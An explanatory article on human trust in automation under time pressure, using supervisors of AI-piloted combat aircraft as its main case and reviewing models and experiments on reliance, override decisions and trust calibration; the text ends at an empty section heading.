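# Human trust in autonomous systems under time pressure, and the human supervisor of AI-piloted aircraft

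## What trust and supervision mean when a machine flies the aircraft

Research on human trust in autonomous systems examines when people overseeing a machine let it act on its own, when they overrule it, and how well those choices fit what the machine can do. Older cases include paper-mill controllers, ship navigation and airliner autopilots. A newer one is the combat jet flown by software. The US Air Force wants 500 of its uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. People in other aircraft or on the ground will direct them, often under time pressure, meaning that they have less time than they need to check the evidence before they must decide.

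In one invented case, an AI pilot (software, usually with learned parts, that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres itself) must hold one altitude and one speed inside a box on the map, turning when it reaches the edge. Another aircraft is flying a few miles to the right. The supervisor, who set the task and can overrule the software, expects a left turn but sees the aircraft bank right. The software may be wrong, or its sensors may have a better track of the other aircraft than the supervisor has, and the right turn will pass safely behind it. The supervisor has a few seconds to let the turn continue or send a different heading. Sending a heading would be an override, which means rejecting or interrupting what the machine advises or does. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), a test pilot's essay for the defence outlet War on the Rocks, describes overriding the software of a collaborative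 combat aircraft (CCA) after a similar turn.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) includes a table, drawn from US Navy data, of roughly how long a pilot takes to react to another aircraft. It gives 0.1 seconds to see an object, 1 to recognise an aircraft, 5 to realise that the two are on a collision course, 4 to choose left or right, 0.4 to move the muscles and 2 for the aircraft to begin to respond. The total is 12.5 seconds, including nine for understanding the danger and choosing a direction. Two jets that meet head-on at 400 knots each close 2.8 nautical miles in that time. The supervisor of an AI pilot must also work out whether the turn on the screen is already the AI's avoiding manoeuvre, a step the table does not include.

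### Trust, reliance and the match between them

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review on which much later work builds, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person achieve their goal in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's advice or leaving it in control, whatever the person feels about it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

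Time is one of those circumstances. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. The reverse can happen in the turning aircraft. A supervisor who thinks the turn is wrong may run out of time to intervene, and an observer who saw only the outcome would mistake this for trust.

Other researchers define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us*, a later conference paper, connects the two definitions in a simple model: a person weighs their attitude of trust against the perceived risk, and this produces the intention. On that model, a supervisor could allow an odd turn over empty desert but stop the same turn near other traffic, because the perceived risk is higher even though their opinion of the software is the same. From here on, *trust* means the attitude.

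Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how well the machine actually does the job. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches that capability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when trust falls short. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function or part of the machine. Suppose an AI pilot turns correctly 99 times in 100 inside a rectangular box and 70 times in 100 when a corner of the box is missing. A supervisor who trusts it "about 90 per cent" everywhere may be nearly right on average, but will watch it too closely in the full box and not closely enough when the corner is missing.

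Poor calibration leads to misuse, which is relying on a machine when it is wrong, and disuse, which is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See take both terms from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system by relying on it for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They had plenty of time, so haste cannot fully explain such errors. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, concluded from earlier research that operators often make both errors.

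Crossing the machine's performance with the person's response gives four outcomes for the turning aircraft.

| | The person accepts the turn | The person overrides the turn |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Sound reliance: the aircraft passes clear | Disuse: the supervisor spoils a good manoeuvre, and may create a conflict |
| **The machine is wrong** | Misuse: the aircraft closes on the traffic | Sound override: the supervisor prevents a collision |

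The table shows why more trust is not always better. If 90 of 100 surprising turns are right and 10 are wrong, a supervisor who accepts them all commits 10 misuses, and one who overrides them all commits 90 disuses. Raising every supervisor's trust moves decisions from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, which reduces disuse but increases misuse. A supervisor can reduce both errors only by telling good turns from bad ones, and that takes time. The errors also differ in their consequences. On a test flight, an unneeded override may waste a few minutes, while failing to override a bad turn may destroy two aircraft, so a careful supervisor may reasonably accept a good deal of disuse. In combat, disuse can be the worse error, because an override may stop a manoeuvre that was protecting someone.

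Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which designers allow when they forget how rare the real danger is. If one flight in 1,000 meets the danger, and a warning catches every such flight but also sounds on one safe flight in 100, crews will hear about ten false warnings for each true one. Misuse, in their account, shows up as failures of monitoring and biased decisions. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. In the example, a supervisor with this bias reads "path clear" on the display and does not look for the other aircraft. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the people around it, leaving the operator to do whatever the automation does not.

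### Four places to supervise from

What a supervisor can do about a wrong turn depends a good deal on where they sit.

An airline pilot who watches an autopilot has the instruments, the view ahead and a display of the autopilot's current mode and target, and can disconnect it and fly by hand. Regulators have long had to assume how quickly pilots will do so. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1* (1965), a circular no longer in force, allowed for a delay of three seconds after an autopilot fault in climb, cruise or descent and one second on a low approach, assuming that one pilot monitors the autopilot at all times. The current federal rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, gives no number and refers to corrective action "within a reasonable period of time". Designers rely on such assumptions, but crews do not always respond as expected. Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately counter a wrong nose-down input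 from an automatic trim function on its 737 MAX. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared that assumption with two fatal flights and an earlier one that landed, and found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

A safety pilot sits in an aircraft that software is flying and can take the controls. The US defence research agency DARPA kept one aboard when it first let AI pilots fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022 (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The safety pilot sees the horizon move and feels each manoeuvre as it begins, but may have very little time to intervene. Two aircraft closing at 800 knots cover half a nautical mile in a little over two seconds, which is less time than the FAA's table allows for choosing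 a direction. A safety pilot in a close fight therefore has to decide beforehand what will make them take over. In those first flights the opponents were simulated, which left more room for error.

A pilot who directs an uncrewed wingman from another aircraft must also fly their own jet. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot used a cockpit interface to send an MQ-20 drone on patrols, move its waypoints and give it threats to engage; in a demonstration the previous November, the pilot had used a tablet, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). In October 2026 another F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a single YFQ-44A, one of the CCA types, and its software worked out the manoeuvres, ExecutiveGov reports. This supervisor sees symbols on a screen and, at close range, perhaps the aircraft itself. They can change an order but have no control stick for the other aircraft.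 How much time they have to respond depends partly on when they last looked. Refocusing the eyes from a panel two feet away to an aircraft a mile off takes one to two seconds, by the FAA's figures, and a pilot busy with a threat to their own jet starts refocusing later. Search recommends that manuals include the operator's spare attention in risk calculations.

An operator on the ground sees only what the data link carries and can send a new heading or task only while the link holds. If a conventional uncrewed aircraft loses contact, it follows a fixed set of actions that people approved in advance. With good traffic sensors, the operator may have more time than a pilot in a cockpit would. The rotorcraft collision-avoidance software used in NASA (2023) gives a caution about 90 seconds before the closest approach and a firm instruction about 30 seconds before it. Any delay in the link shortens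 those times, and the operator of a combat aircraft manoeuvring hard near others will seldom get 90 seconds' warning.

In all four positions, it also matters what happens if the supervisor does nothing. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop can stop an action that would otherwise proceed. If the supervisor responds too late, an action that needs approval does not happen, but one that needs a veto to stop it does. One person can hold both roles on the same flight. According to Search, software may one day control a CCA from engine start to the return to base, except for choosing targets and using weapons. The supervisor of such an aircraft would be on the loop for its maneuvers and in the loop for its use of weapons.

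### Written rules and learned behaviour

An ordinary autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote down and a pilot can look up. The FAA's guidance on such systems, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), specifies even which way the aircraft turns. When a pilot first engages the heading mode, the autopilot should take the shorter way round to the chosen heading. Once the mode is active, the aircraft must turn the way the pilot turns the knob. A pilot on a heading of 010 degrees who then turns the knob clockwise to 200 gets a right turn of 190 degrees, even though a left turn would be only 170. If the aircraft turns left, the pilot can tell that something has broken without having to interpret the autopilot's behavior.

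Written rules can confuse people too. The same guidance warns that some versions of the mode that levels an aircraft at a chosen altitude have confused crews in service and could lead them to miss the altitude. But a pilot confused by a written rule can find it afterwards and learn it.

Developers don't write rules for the learned parts of an AI pilot, but run the software through many simulated flights and adjust its internal numbers until the results improve. The trained software turns inputs into manoeuvres that did well in training. Its behaviour in a new situation depends on how that situation resembles the training ones, in ways that a person may not notice. Search's example in War on the Rocks is a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot simply adjusts the route, but the software may cut across the corner to cover more ground. By the same reasoning, he suggests, software that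 has learned to support ground troops over a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support task over an area of another shape. A supervisor who expects the software to find the same things difficult as a human pilot will then be watching at the wrong moments.

Pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, and with an autopilot they are nearly always right. But an AI pilot is useful partly because it can find manoeuvres that its supervisor did not think of, so a surprise may be a fault or a useful manoeuvre. Search fears that without guidance, operators under stress will reject whatever they do not understand, which would be disuse on a large scale. He recommends telling operators to expect surprises and judge each on its merits. That is reasonable on a long patrol, but a supervisor with four seconds cannot do much judging, and it may be safer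 for them to keep the old habit of stopping anything unexpected.

Experience helps less than one would hope, because the software changes. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, says in Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) that people "have to accumulate a basis for trust over time". He also recalls flying in an AI-flown F-16 whose testers collected data in the air, ran a million simulations and adjusted the software overnight before it flew again the next day. After such an update, some of what a pilot has learned applies only to the old version. Testers can still fly one version many times and count how often it turns correctly, and Search argues for relying on such probabilities over gut feeling. A supervisor can use that frequency to decide how closely to watch, but not to tell whether the current turn is one of the bad ones.

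### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories such as Lee and See's separate causes that people often confuse, which helps researchers decide what to measure, but they do not provide error rates. Laboratory experiments do, because the experimenter sets how often the machine is wrong and how long people have to decide, and so knows which decisions were mistakes. However, the volunteers seldom risk anything, and a result from one task may not apply to another. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, pointed out that earlier studies had not compared trust across domains within a single study.

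Studies in flight restore the danger missing from simulation, but their samples are small and they measure trust indirectly. Researchers working with DARPA put sensors in the cockpits of L-29 jet trainers to record pilots' bodily responses while an AI pilot handled the dogfight, and DARPA claims only that the readings give clues to whether the pilot trusts it. Test programmes show that a system can perform a task under stated conditions, with specialists on call. They can also reveal what simulation missed, as when the X-62A flights differed in some respects from the simulated results. But a test covers only the situation that the testers set up. The NTSB found that when Boeing tried out the 737 MAX trim fault in a simulator, its testers moved the stabiliser but left out the other warnings that the same sensor failure would set off. The crews who later met the fault in flight had to deal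 with all of them together.

Service records cover enough flying to capture rare events, including false alarms, but the equipment is not assigned at random, and crews may not report an event that had no consequences. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single flight almost second by second from its recorders, but because they start from accidents, they cannot tell how often the same behaviour ended well. Written rules for weapons show what a government asks of its supervisors, though outsiders mostly depend on reports they cannot check to learn what those supervisors do in war. Pilots' own testimony is the best source for what a supervisor noticed and why they acted, but few pilots speak in public, and some of them speak for a programme they helped to build.

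## How people weigh a machine's advice when time is short: the models

A supervisor who sees the AI pilot bank right, towards the traffic, must decide whether the aircraft will pass clear. The evidence arrives over several seconds, and the supervisor can stop gathering it at any point. Psychologists model such choices as a race in which evidence for each answer builds up until one answer has enough. One such model is the linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote (2008) proposed in *The simplest complete model of choice response time* as a simpler version of older models. Researchers have since fitted it to decisions about aircraft.

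### A race between two answers

In this model each answer has an accumulator, a running total of the evidence for it. The total begins at a random starting point between zero and some maximum, so one answer may have a head start for no good reason. From there it rises in a straight line. The rate of the rise also varies from one decision to the next, around an average that is higher for the correct answer as long as the person can read the situation at all. The person gives whichever answer first reaches the threshold, which is the amount of evidence they require before committing themselves. An accumulator that starts at k and rises at rate v reaches a threshold b after

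(b − k) / v

seconds. The response time is the shorter of the two results, plus a fixed allowance for seeing the display and moving the hand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two aircraft are on a collision course. The "conflict" accumulator starts at 10 and gains 45 units a second, while the "clear" accumulator starts at 30 and gains 30. With the threshold at 100, "conflict" reaches it in 2.0 seconds and "clear" in 2.3, so the supervisor answers correctly. If the supervisor has only a second and settles for a threshold of 55, "conflict" reaches it in 1.0 second but "clear" in 0.8, so the answer is wrong, even though the supervisor reads the same display equally well. The evidence favors "conflict", but that accumulator doesn't catch up with "clear" until both reach 70, so at any lower threshold the head start decides the answer.

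In the model, people meet a deadline by lowering the threshold, which reduces accuracy because the evidence for the right answer has less time to overtake a wrong answer that started ahead. Errors made in haste should therefore be faster than correct answers. Brown and Heathcote checked this against a 1998 experiment by Ratcliff and Rouder, in which three people judged patches of pixels as bright or dark about 8,000 times each. When the instructions stressed speed, and a "too slow" message appeared after 0.55 seconds, people took less than half as long as when the instructions stressed accuracy. On the easiest patches, one hurried participant averaged 0.331 seconds for correct answers and 0.265 for wrong ones. When the instructions stressed accuracy, errors were slower than correct answers. Brown and Heathcote reproduced this reversal by changing the threshold and the spread of starting points,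 without changing the rates.

Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, reviewed studies of tasks more realistic than judging a patch of pixels, including simulated air traffic control, driving and the surveillance of ships. Average response times were up to about ten seconds. Every study in the review that raised time pressure found that people lowered their thresholds. In conflict detection they also leaned towards answering "conflict", which reduces the risk of missing a collision but causes more false alarms. In the ship task, people with tighter deadlines gathered evidence faster, but the rates for the right and wrong answers became more similar, so accuracy still fell. They also had less attention to spare for a second task, responding to occasional signals. An F-22 pilot who directs a drone must also fly the F-22, which is more demanding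 than responding to occasional signals.

The model assumes that the rate stays constant throughout a decision. Brown and Heathcote accept that this may fail when the information changes partway. The assumption fits the supervisor's job badly, because the information changes continually while an aircraft is turning.

### What advice does to the race

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) used the model to study how people combine a machine's advice with what they see. Their 24 participants, students and members of the public, watched pairs of aircraft at the same altitude fly towards a crossing point and judged whether the two would come within five nautical miles of each other. None of the cases was marginal. The conflicting pairs would pass within 1.5 miles of each other, and the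 others would stay at least 8.5 miles apart. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two days, half unaided and half with a decision aid that was wrong once in every ten trials.

People were right 89 per cent of the time without advice. Correct advice raised that to 94 per cent, and wrong advice lowered it to 73 per cent. Correct advice did not make people faster. They took about 2.1 seconds with it and 2.0 without. They took 2.5 seconds when they answered correctly despite wrong advice. Participants who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

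Response times help to distinguish two ways advice might work. Suppose that in the invented collision course, with the threshold at 100, the aid wrongly advises "clear". If advice excites its own answer, the "clear" rate might rise from 30 to 36. The "clear" accumulator then finishes in 1.9 seconds, just ahead of "conflict", and the supervisor is wrong sooner than before. With enough excitation, the advice could trigger an answer before the supervisor had looked at the aircraft. If advice instead inhibits the opposing answer, the "conflict" rate might drop from 45 to 40, and the supervisor still answers correctly but takes 2.25 seconds. If the rate drops to 36, "conflict" needs 2.5 seconds and "clear" finishes first. Inhibition can therefore cause errors too, but it cannot carry any accumulator to the threshold, so the supervisor still needs some evidence from the display.

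Strickland and colleagues found a little excitation and much more inhibition. Their estimates of inhibition were roughly 10 to 13 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2 to 3 for excitation. In simulations from the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of the benefit of correct advice and most of the harm of wrong advice.

The payment scheme may have encouraged this. A correct answer earned one point and most errors lost one, but accepting wrong advice lost nine. A participant who accepted all 600 recommendations in a block would have gained 540 points and lost 540, earning no bonus. The experimenters did not reveal the exact weights, but they warned participants that the penalty for accepting wrong advice would be substantially larger than for rejecting correct advice. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that people may use advice differently when the penalty for accepting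 a bad recommendation is small.

People also use advice differently when the aid is more accurate. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) repeated the conflict task with aids that were right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Participants treated the 75 per cent aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95 per cent aid, they counted the advice as evidence for the answer it recommended, which is the excitation that had been weak in the earlier study. People who did this more also reported more trust. In the race, then, a supervisor with high trust needs less evidence from the display to agree with the machine.

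The 2021 experiment allowed eight seconds for decisions that took about two, so we can only infer how its results apply when time is short. The inference is worrying because, if advice slows answers that oppose it, the supervisor's correct objections will be the slowest responses and the first to miss a deadline. Boag and colleagues warn that these objections may become unacceptably slow under high time pressure.

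### When a supervisor improves on the machine

Whether a supervisor's sound overrides outweigh the needless ones depends on three quantities. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and f the share of its correct actions that the supervisor spoils. Out of N decisions the machine gets N × e wrong, and the supervisor rescues N × e × d of these. It gets N × (1 − e) right, and the supervisor spoils N × (1 − e) × f of those. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, supervision pays when

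e × d > (1 − e) × f.

This assumes that an override puts something better in place of a bad action. The figures below are illustrative, for 1,000 decisions.

| | e | d | f | Errors corrected | Good actions spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 5% | 60% | 3% | 30 | 28.5 | +1.5 |
| Haste lowers d | 5% | 40% | 3% | 20 | 28.5 | −8.5 |
| A better machine | 1% | 60% | 3% | 6 | 29.7 | −23.7 |

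In the first row, a supervisor who catches most errors and spoils only three good actions in a hundred barely breaks even, because good actions outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. In the last row the ratio is 99 to 1, and the same supervisor does about five times as much harm as good. To break even there, they would have to spoil no more than 0.6 per cent of good actions.

In the Strickland experiment, the aid erred on 10 per cent of trials. People corrected 73 per cent of its errors but answered wrongly on 6 per cent of the trials where it was right. Per 100 decisions, they therefore corrected 7.3 errors and introduced 5.4. Person and aid together were right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the aid alone and 89 per cent for the person alone. If the same people had always gone with their own answer, they would have corrected 8.9 errors and introduced 9.9, a small net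 loss. Seeing the advice made them worse at catching the aid's errors but much less likely to answer wrongly when it was right.

The gain is sometimes even smaller. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, unaided people scored 83.68 per cent, while people with an aid that was 88 per cent reliable scored 88.67. That is less than one percentage point better than the aid alone, even though unaided participants got 97 per cent right on the six events that the experimenters used to test the aid's errors.

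Errors seldom cost the same as needless overrides. If an uncorrected error costs w times as much as a spoiled good action, the condition becomes

w × e × d > (1 − e) × f.

With the better machine in the table, supervision does more good than harm once w exceeds about 5, or about 1.4 in the hurried case. If the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and d and f stay at 60 and 3 per cent, w must exceed about 50. On a test flight near other traffic, w is far higher than 50, so even a clumsy supervisor is worth having. In combat, where disuse can be the worse error, w could fall below 1.

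The weight also affects how much a supervisor should rely on the machine's advice. Under the Strickland payment scheme, turning an accepted error into a correct answer was worth ten points and avoiding a needless rejection was worth two, so w was 5. At the average accuracies, participants would have earned about 3.11 Australian dollars per aided block, compared with about 3.46 if they had ignored the aid and performed as they did unaided. By this estimate, the advice lowered their pay even though it raised their accuracy.

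The hurried row in the table keeps f at 3 per cent, which is questionable because haste may change both d and f. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more correct advice but also resisted more wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, the average weight people gave AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. If haste cuts d to 40 per cent but halves f to 1.5 per cent, the supervisor corrects 20 errors and spoils about 14 good actions, a better balance than with enough time. But the lean towards "conflict" that Boag and colleagues describe would push f up. To tell whether haste has made supervision worthless, researchers therefore need to measure how many good actions people spoil as well as how many machine errors they miss.

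The results also depend on what happens when time runs out. Suppose the supervisor in the first row fails to respond to one decision in ten. A supervisor on the loop then corrects 27 errors and spoils about 26 good actions, which is hardly a change from before. With a supervisor in the loop, the missed responses block a tenth of all actions, good and bad, so the arrangement prevents 32 errors but spoils about 121 good actions. A government may still want that arrangement for weapons, where w is very large, but it would be hard to accept for manoeuvres.

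### How trust moves after successes and failures

The values of d and f also change as a supervisor learns what to expect from the machine. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked that learning. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants chose from memory, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and chose again. Participants then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

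A correct recommendation raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took nearly three good recommendations to make up for one bad one. The size of these changes did not detectably depend on the aid's reliability. Average trust still finished at about 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability, because people with less reliable aids saw more failures. Trust ratings are not estimates of probability, even though these averages look close to the aids' true reliability percentages.

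People also judged the aid partly by results that were not entirely its doing. When they had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer, although the advice was equally bad in both cases. A supervisor who reacts the same way will lose less trust in the AI pilot after a bad turn if the other aircraft happens to move out of the way.

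Trust that moves in steps of this size would track the error rate of a very reliable machine poorly. If an AI pilot makes one bad turn in 100, trust has 99 good turns in which to recover, so it will stay near the top of the scale almost all the time. The same would be true of a machine ten times better. This suggests that a supervisor would feel very little difference between a 1 per cent and a 0.1 per cent error rate, although the break-even condition depends on that difference. However, this extrapolates a long way from a picture-memory task in which participants risked only part of a bonus of one to five dollars.

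Nor does everyone lose trust faster than they gain it. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted an equation to each supervisor's trust:

next trust = A × present trust + B × recent performance + G.

A sets how much of the present trust carries over to the next moment, B sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and G raises or lowers trust by a constant amount. Performance means how well the machine has done lately compared with a benchmark based on its longer record. An ordinary linear model uses the same three numbers whether the machine performs well or badly. Williams and colleagues let the equation switch to a second set of numbers when performance falls below expectation, and added rules to keep trust between 0 and 100 per cent.

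The researchers tested the model on 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or draw them together to detect survivors more reliably. While supervising, they also did subtraction problems for points and reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. For 59.2 per cent of participants, labelled "ambivalent", trust carried over about equally in good and bad spells. Another 32.6 per cent were "pessimistic", losing trust quickly and gaining it slowly, and about 8 per cent were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern.

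The evidence for these groups is limited. There were only about four optimists, and the researchers sorted participants by A alone. In the pessimists' equation, the fitted B is negative, so better performance slightly lowers trust. It is hard to believe that people reacted this way, and the negative value may only mean that something other than the search results affected their trust. Even so, the group equations had smaller worst-case errors on a second session than a single equation for everyone. An aircraft display that adapted to its supervisor's trust would have to allow for such differences between people.

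The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues measured reactions to separate right and wrong answers, while Williams and colleagues measured reactions to a search that went better or worse by degrees. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* points out that researchers define and measure trust inconsistently, which makes such results hard to combine. Neither study made people decide against a tight deadline. The supervisor of an AI pilot will see both kinds of performance, with an occasional turn that is clearly bad and long stretches of flying that are only somewhat better or worse than expected.

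### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Handling these rare and difficult cases requires skills that fade without practice, and the machine now does the routine work that used to provide that practice. Watching the machine is also difficult. If designers brought it in because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it comes and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

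In the break-even condition, a better machine lowers e, which by itself makes supervision harder to justify. If Bainbridge is right, it also gives the supervisor less practice, which lowers d and probably raises f. The 2022 Strickland results add another reason for d to fall, since people counted a highly reliable aid's advice as evidence. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes operators of reliable systems as liable to become complacent, over-reliant or "unduly diffident". The argument implies that operators of the best systems may need the most training, because they learn so little from the work itself. It does not imply that designers should keep machines unreliable.

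Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested part of this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As designers automated more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, people with more automation performed worse and were less aware of the situation. This harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, a point that an AI pilot is well past. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a study of power-grid analysis, cites the meta-analysis for the finding that errors do the most damage at the highest levels of automation.

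The meta-analysis supports Bainbridge on what happens at the moment of failure. It provides less evidence on the erosion of skill, because the loss pilots complain of takes months or years, and volunteers in a short experiment have no long-held skill to lose. Later researchers have also disputed whether the trade-off extends to expert work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported that it was absent in realistic nuclear control-room work, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested for it. The question remains unsettled. If trained crews in a realistic setting escape the effect, the laboratory results make the prospects for military pilots look worse than they are.

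The Strickland experiment made supervision easier in the respects that worried Bainbridge. Participants made 1,200 decisions unaided, which kept them in practice, and they received the right answer after every error. They also met 120 wrong recommendations in their 1,200 aided decisions, whereas a supervisor whose machine errs once in 1,000 decisions would have met about one.

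## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and reliance

According to the accumulator model, a person short of time settles for less evidence, but the model does not specify which evidence they give up. A hurried supervisor could accept the machine's advice without checking the display, or ignore the advice and act on a first impression. Experimenters have tested this by giving people a decision aid and a time limit, and some researchers now treat the answer as known. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much work people hand over to AI tools, cites seven studies as "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. It then tests its measure on 20 people who had one hour to build a web application with AI tools and 20 others who had four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure would score the hurried group higher. The seven studies do not include an experiment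 that looked for the effect and did not find it, and one of them has a more complicated result than its title suggests.

### Whether hurried people rely more

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants with less time followed the aid more often. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, and worsened it when reliability was low.

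Following an automated aid more often under time pressure can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how reliable the aid is. In an invented example, a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time without a deadline and 65 per cent with one. Without a deadline, they follow the aid on 70 per cent of decisions, regardless of whether it is right, and use their own judgement on the rest. With a deadline, they follow it on 95 per cent. The deadline then raises joint accuracy from 90.5 to 93.5 per cent if the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, but lowers it from 69.5 to 65 per cent if the aid is right only 65 per cent of the time.

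Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might even stop people from underusing reliable aids. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe a related experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and scored lower than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, people tended to follow the aid and scored at least as well as it would have alone. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. People who can see the target for themselves lose less by ignoring the aid.

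The habit of complying with an automated aid under time pressure can persist after the pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students worked through two sessions with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Those who had been under time pressure in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid, and did just as well. The habit worked well with such an accurate aid, but a supervisor who learned it in a rushed exercise might carry it into a long patrol with less reliable software and never use the available time to check.

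*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports the experiment that found no detectable effect of time pressure on reliance. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds for each bag. After a glimpse of the whole image, they could uncover only about a sixteenth of it at a time with the mouse, which let the experimenters record how much they searched. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time gave a red or green signal before the bag appeared. Participants were right 83.7 per cent of the time with 5 seconds and 90.4 per cent with 10. The aid's effect on accuracy, speed and the amount searched did not detectably differ between the two groups.

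Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons. Earlier experiments hurried people much more, which may have left them little choice but to depend on the aid. The aid in this experiment was also only moderately reliable, and the task was not very hard. Participants were right 88.3 per cent of the time alone, more often than the aid was, and 86.3 per cent of the time with its advice. They may have noticed that relying on it more would be a mistake.

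The title of Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, is stronger than their data support. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was one person or two. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system and answered again, with no time limit on either answer. The system was right on 92.3 per cent of trials, and participants were told so in the instructions.

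The reported averages imply that first answers were right about 63 per cent of the time after 2 seconds of viewing and 68 per cent after 10. Final answers were right 77.6 and 79.8 per cent of the time, so the advice closed about half of the gap. Participants changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of trials with the shortest viewing time and 14.8 per cent with the longest. Hua and colleagues call this greater reliance, but they also point to a simpler cause. Hurried participants were wrong more often at first, so they disagreed more often with a system that is nearly always right. By a rough count, participants made 48 changes for every 100 wrong first answers after 2 seconds and 46 after 10, so time pressure seems to have increased their errors but hardly changed their tendency to defer to the system.

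Hua and colleagues had also expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its starting value in the 2-second condition and by 31 per cent in the 10-second condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two wrong recommendations in each condition, too few to establish whether time pressure had an effect. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same overall pattern, which was not significant either.

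Participants' confidence in their first answer affected their reliance on the system more than time pressure did. Those who had called their answer a guess switched to match the system on 30 per cent of trials when it was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. Those who had answered "definitely" switched on 6.7 per cent of trials in both cases. Confidence therefore reduced switching to good advice about as much as switching to bad advice. Similarly, the 28 participants in the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who gave AI advice more weight under time pressure, tended to rely on it less when they were more confident in their unaided decisions. Time pressure may often increase reliance by lowering confidence, since a person who has had two seconds to look has good reason to feel unsure.

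Using automation more often is also different from deferring to it. In a missile-strike planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more when they had less time, but did not detectably change how they solved the problem.

### Whether the person adds anything

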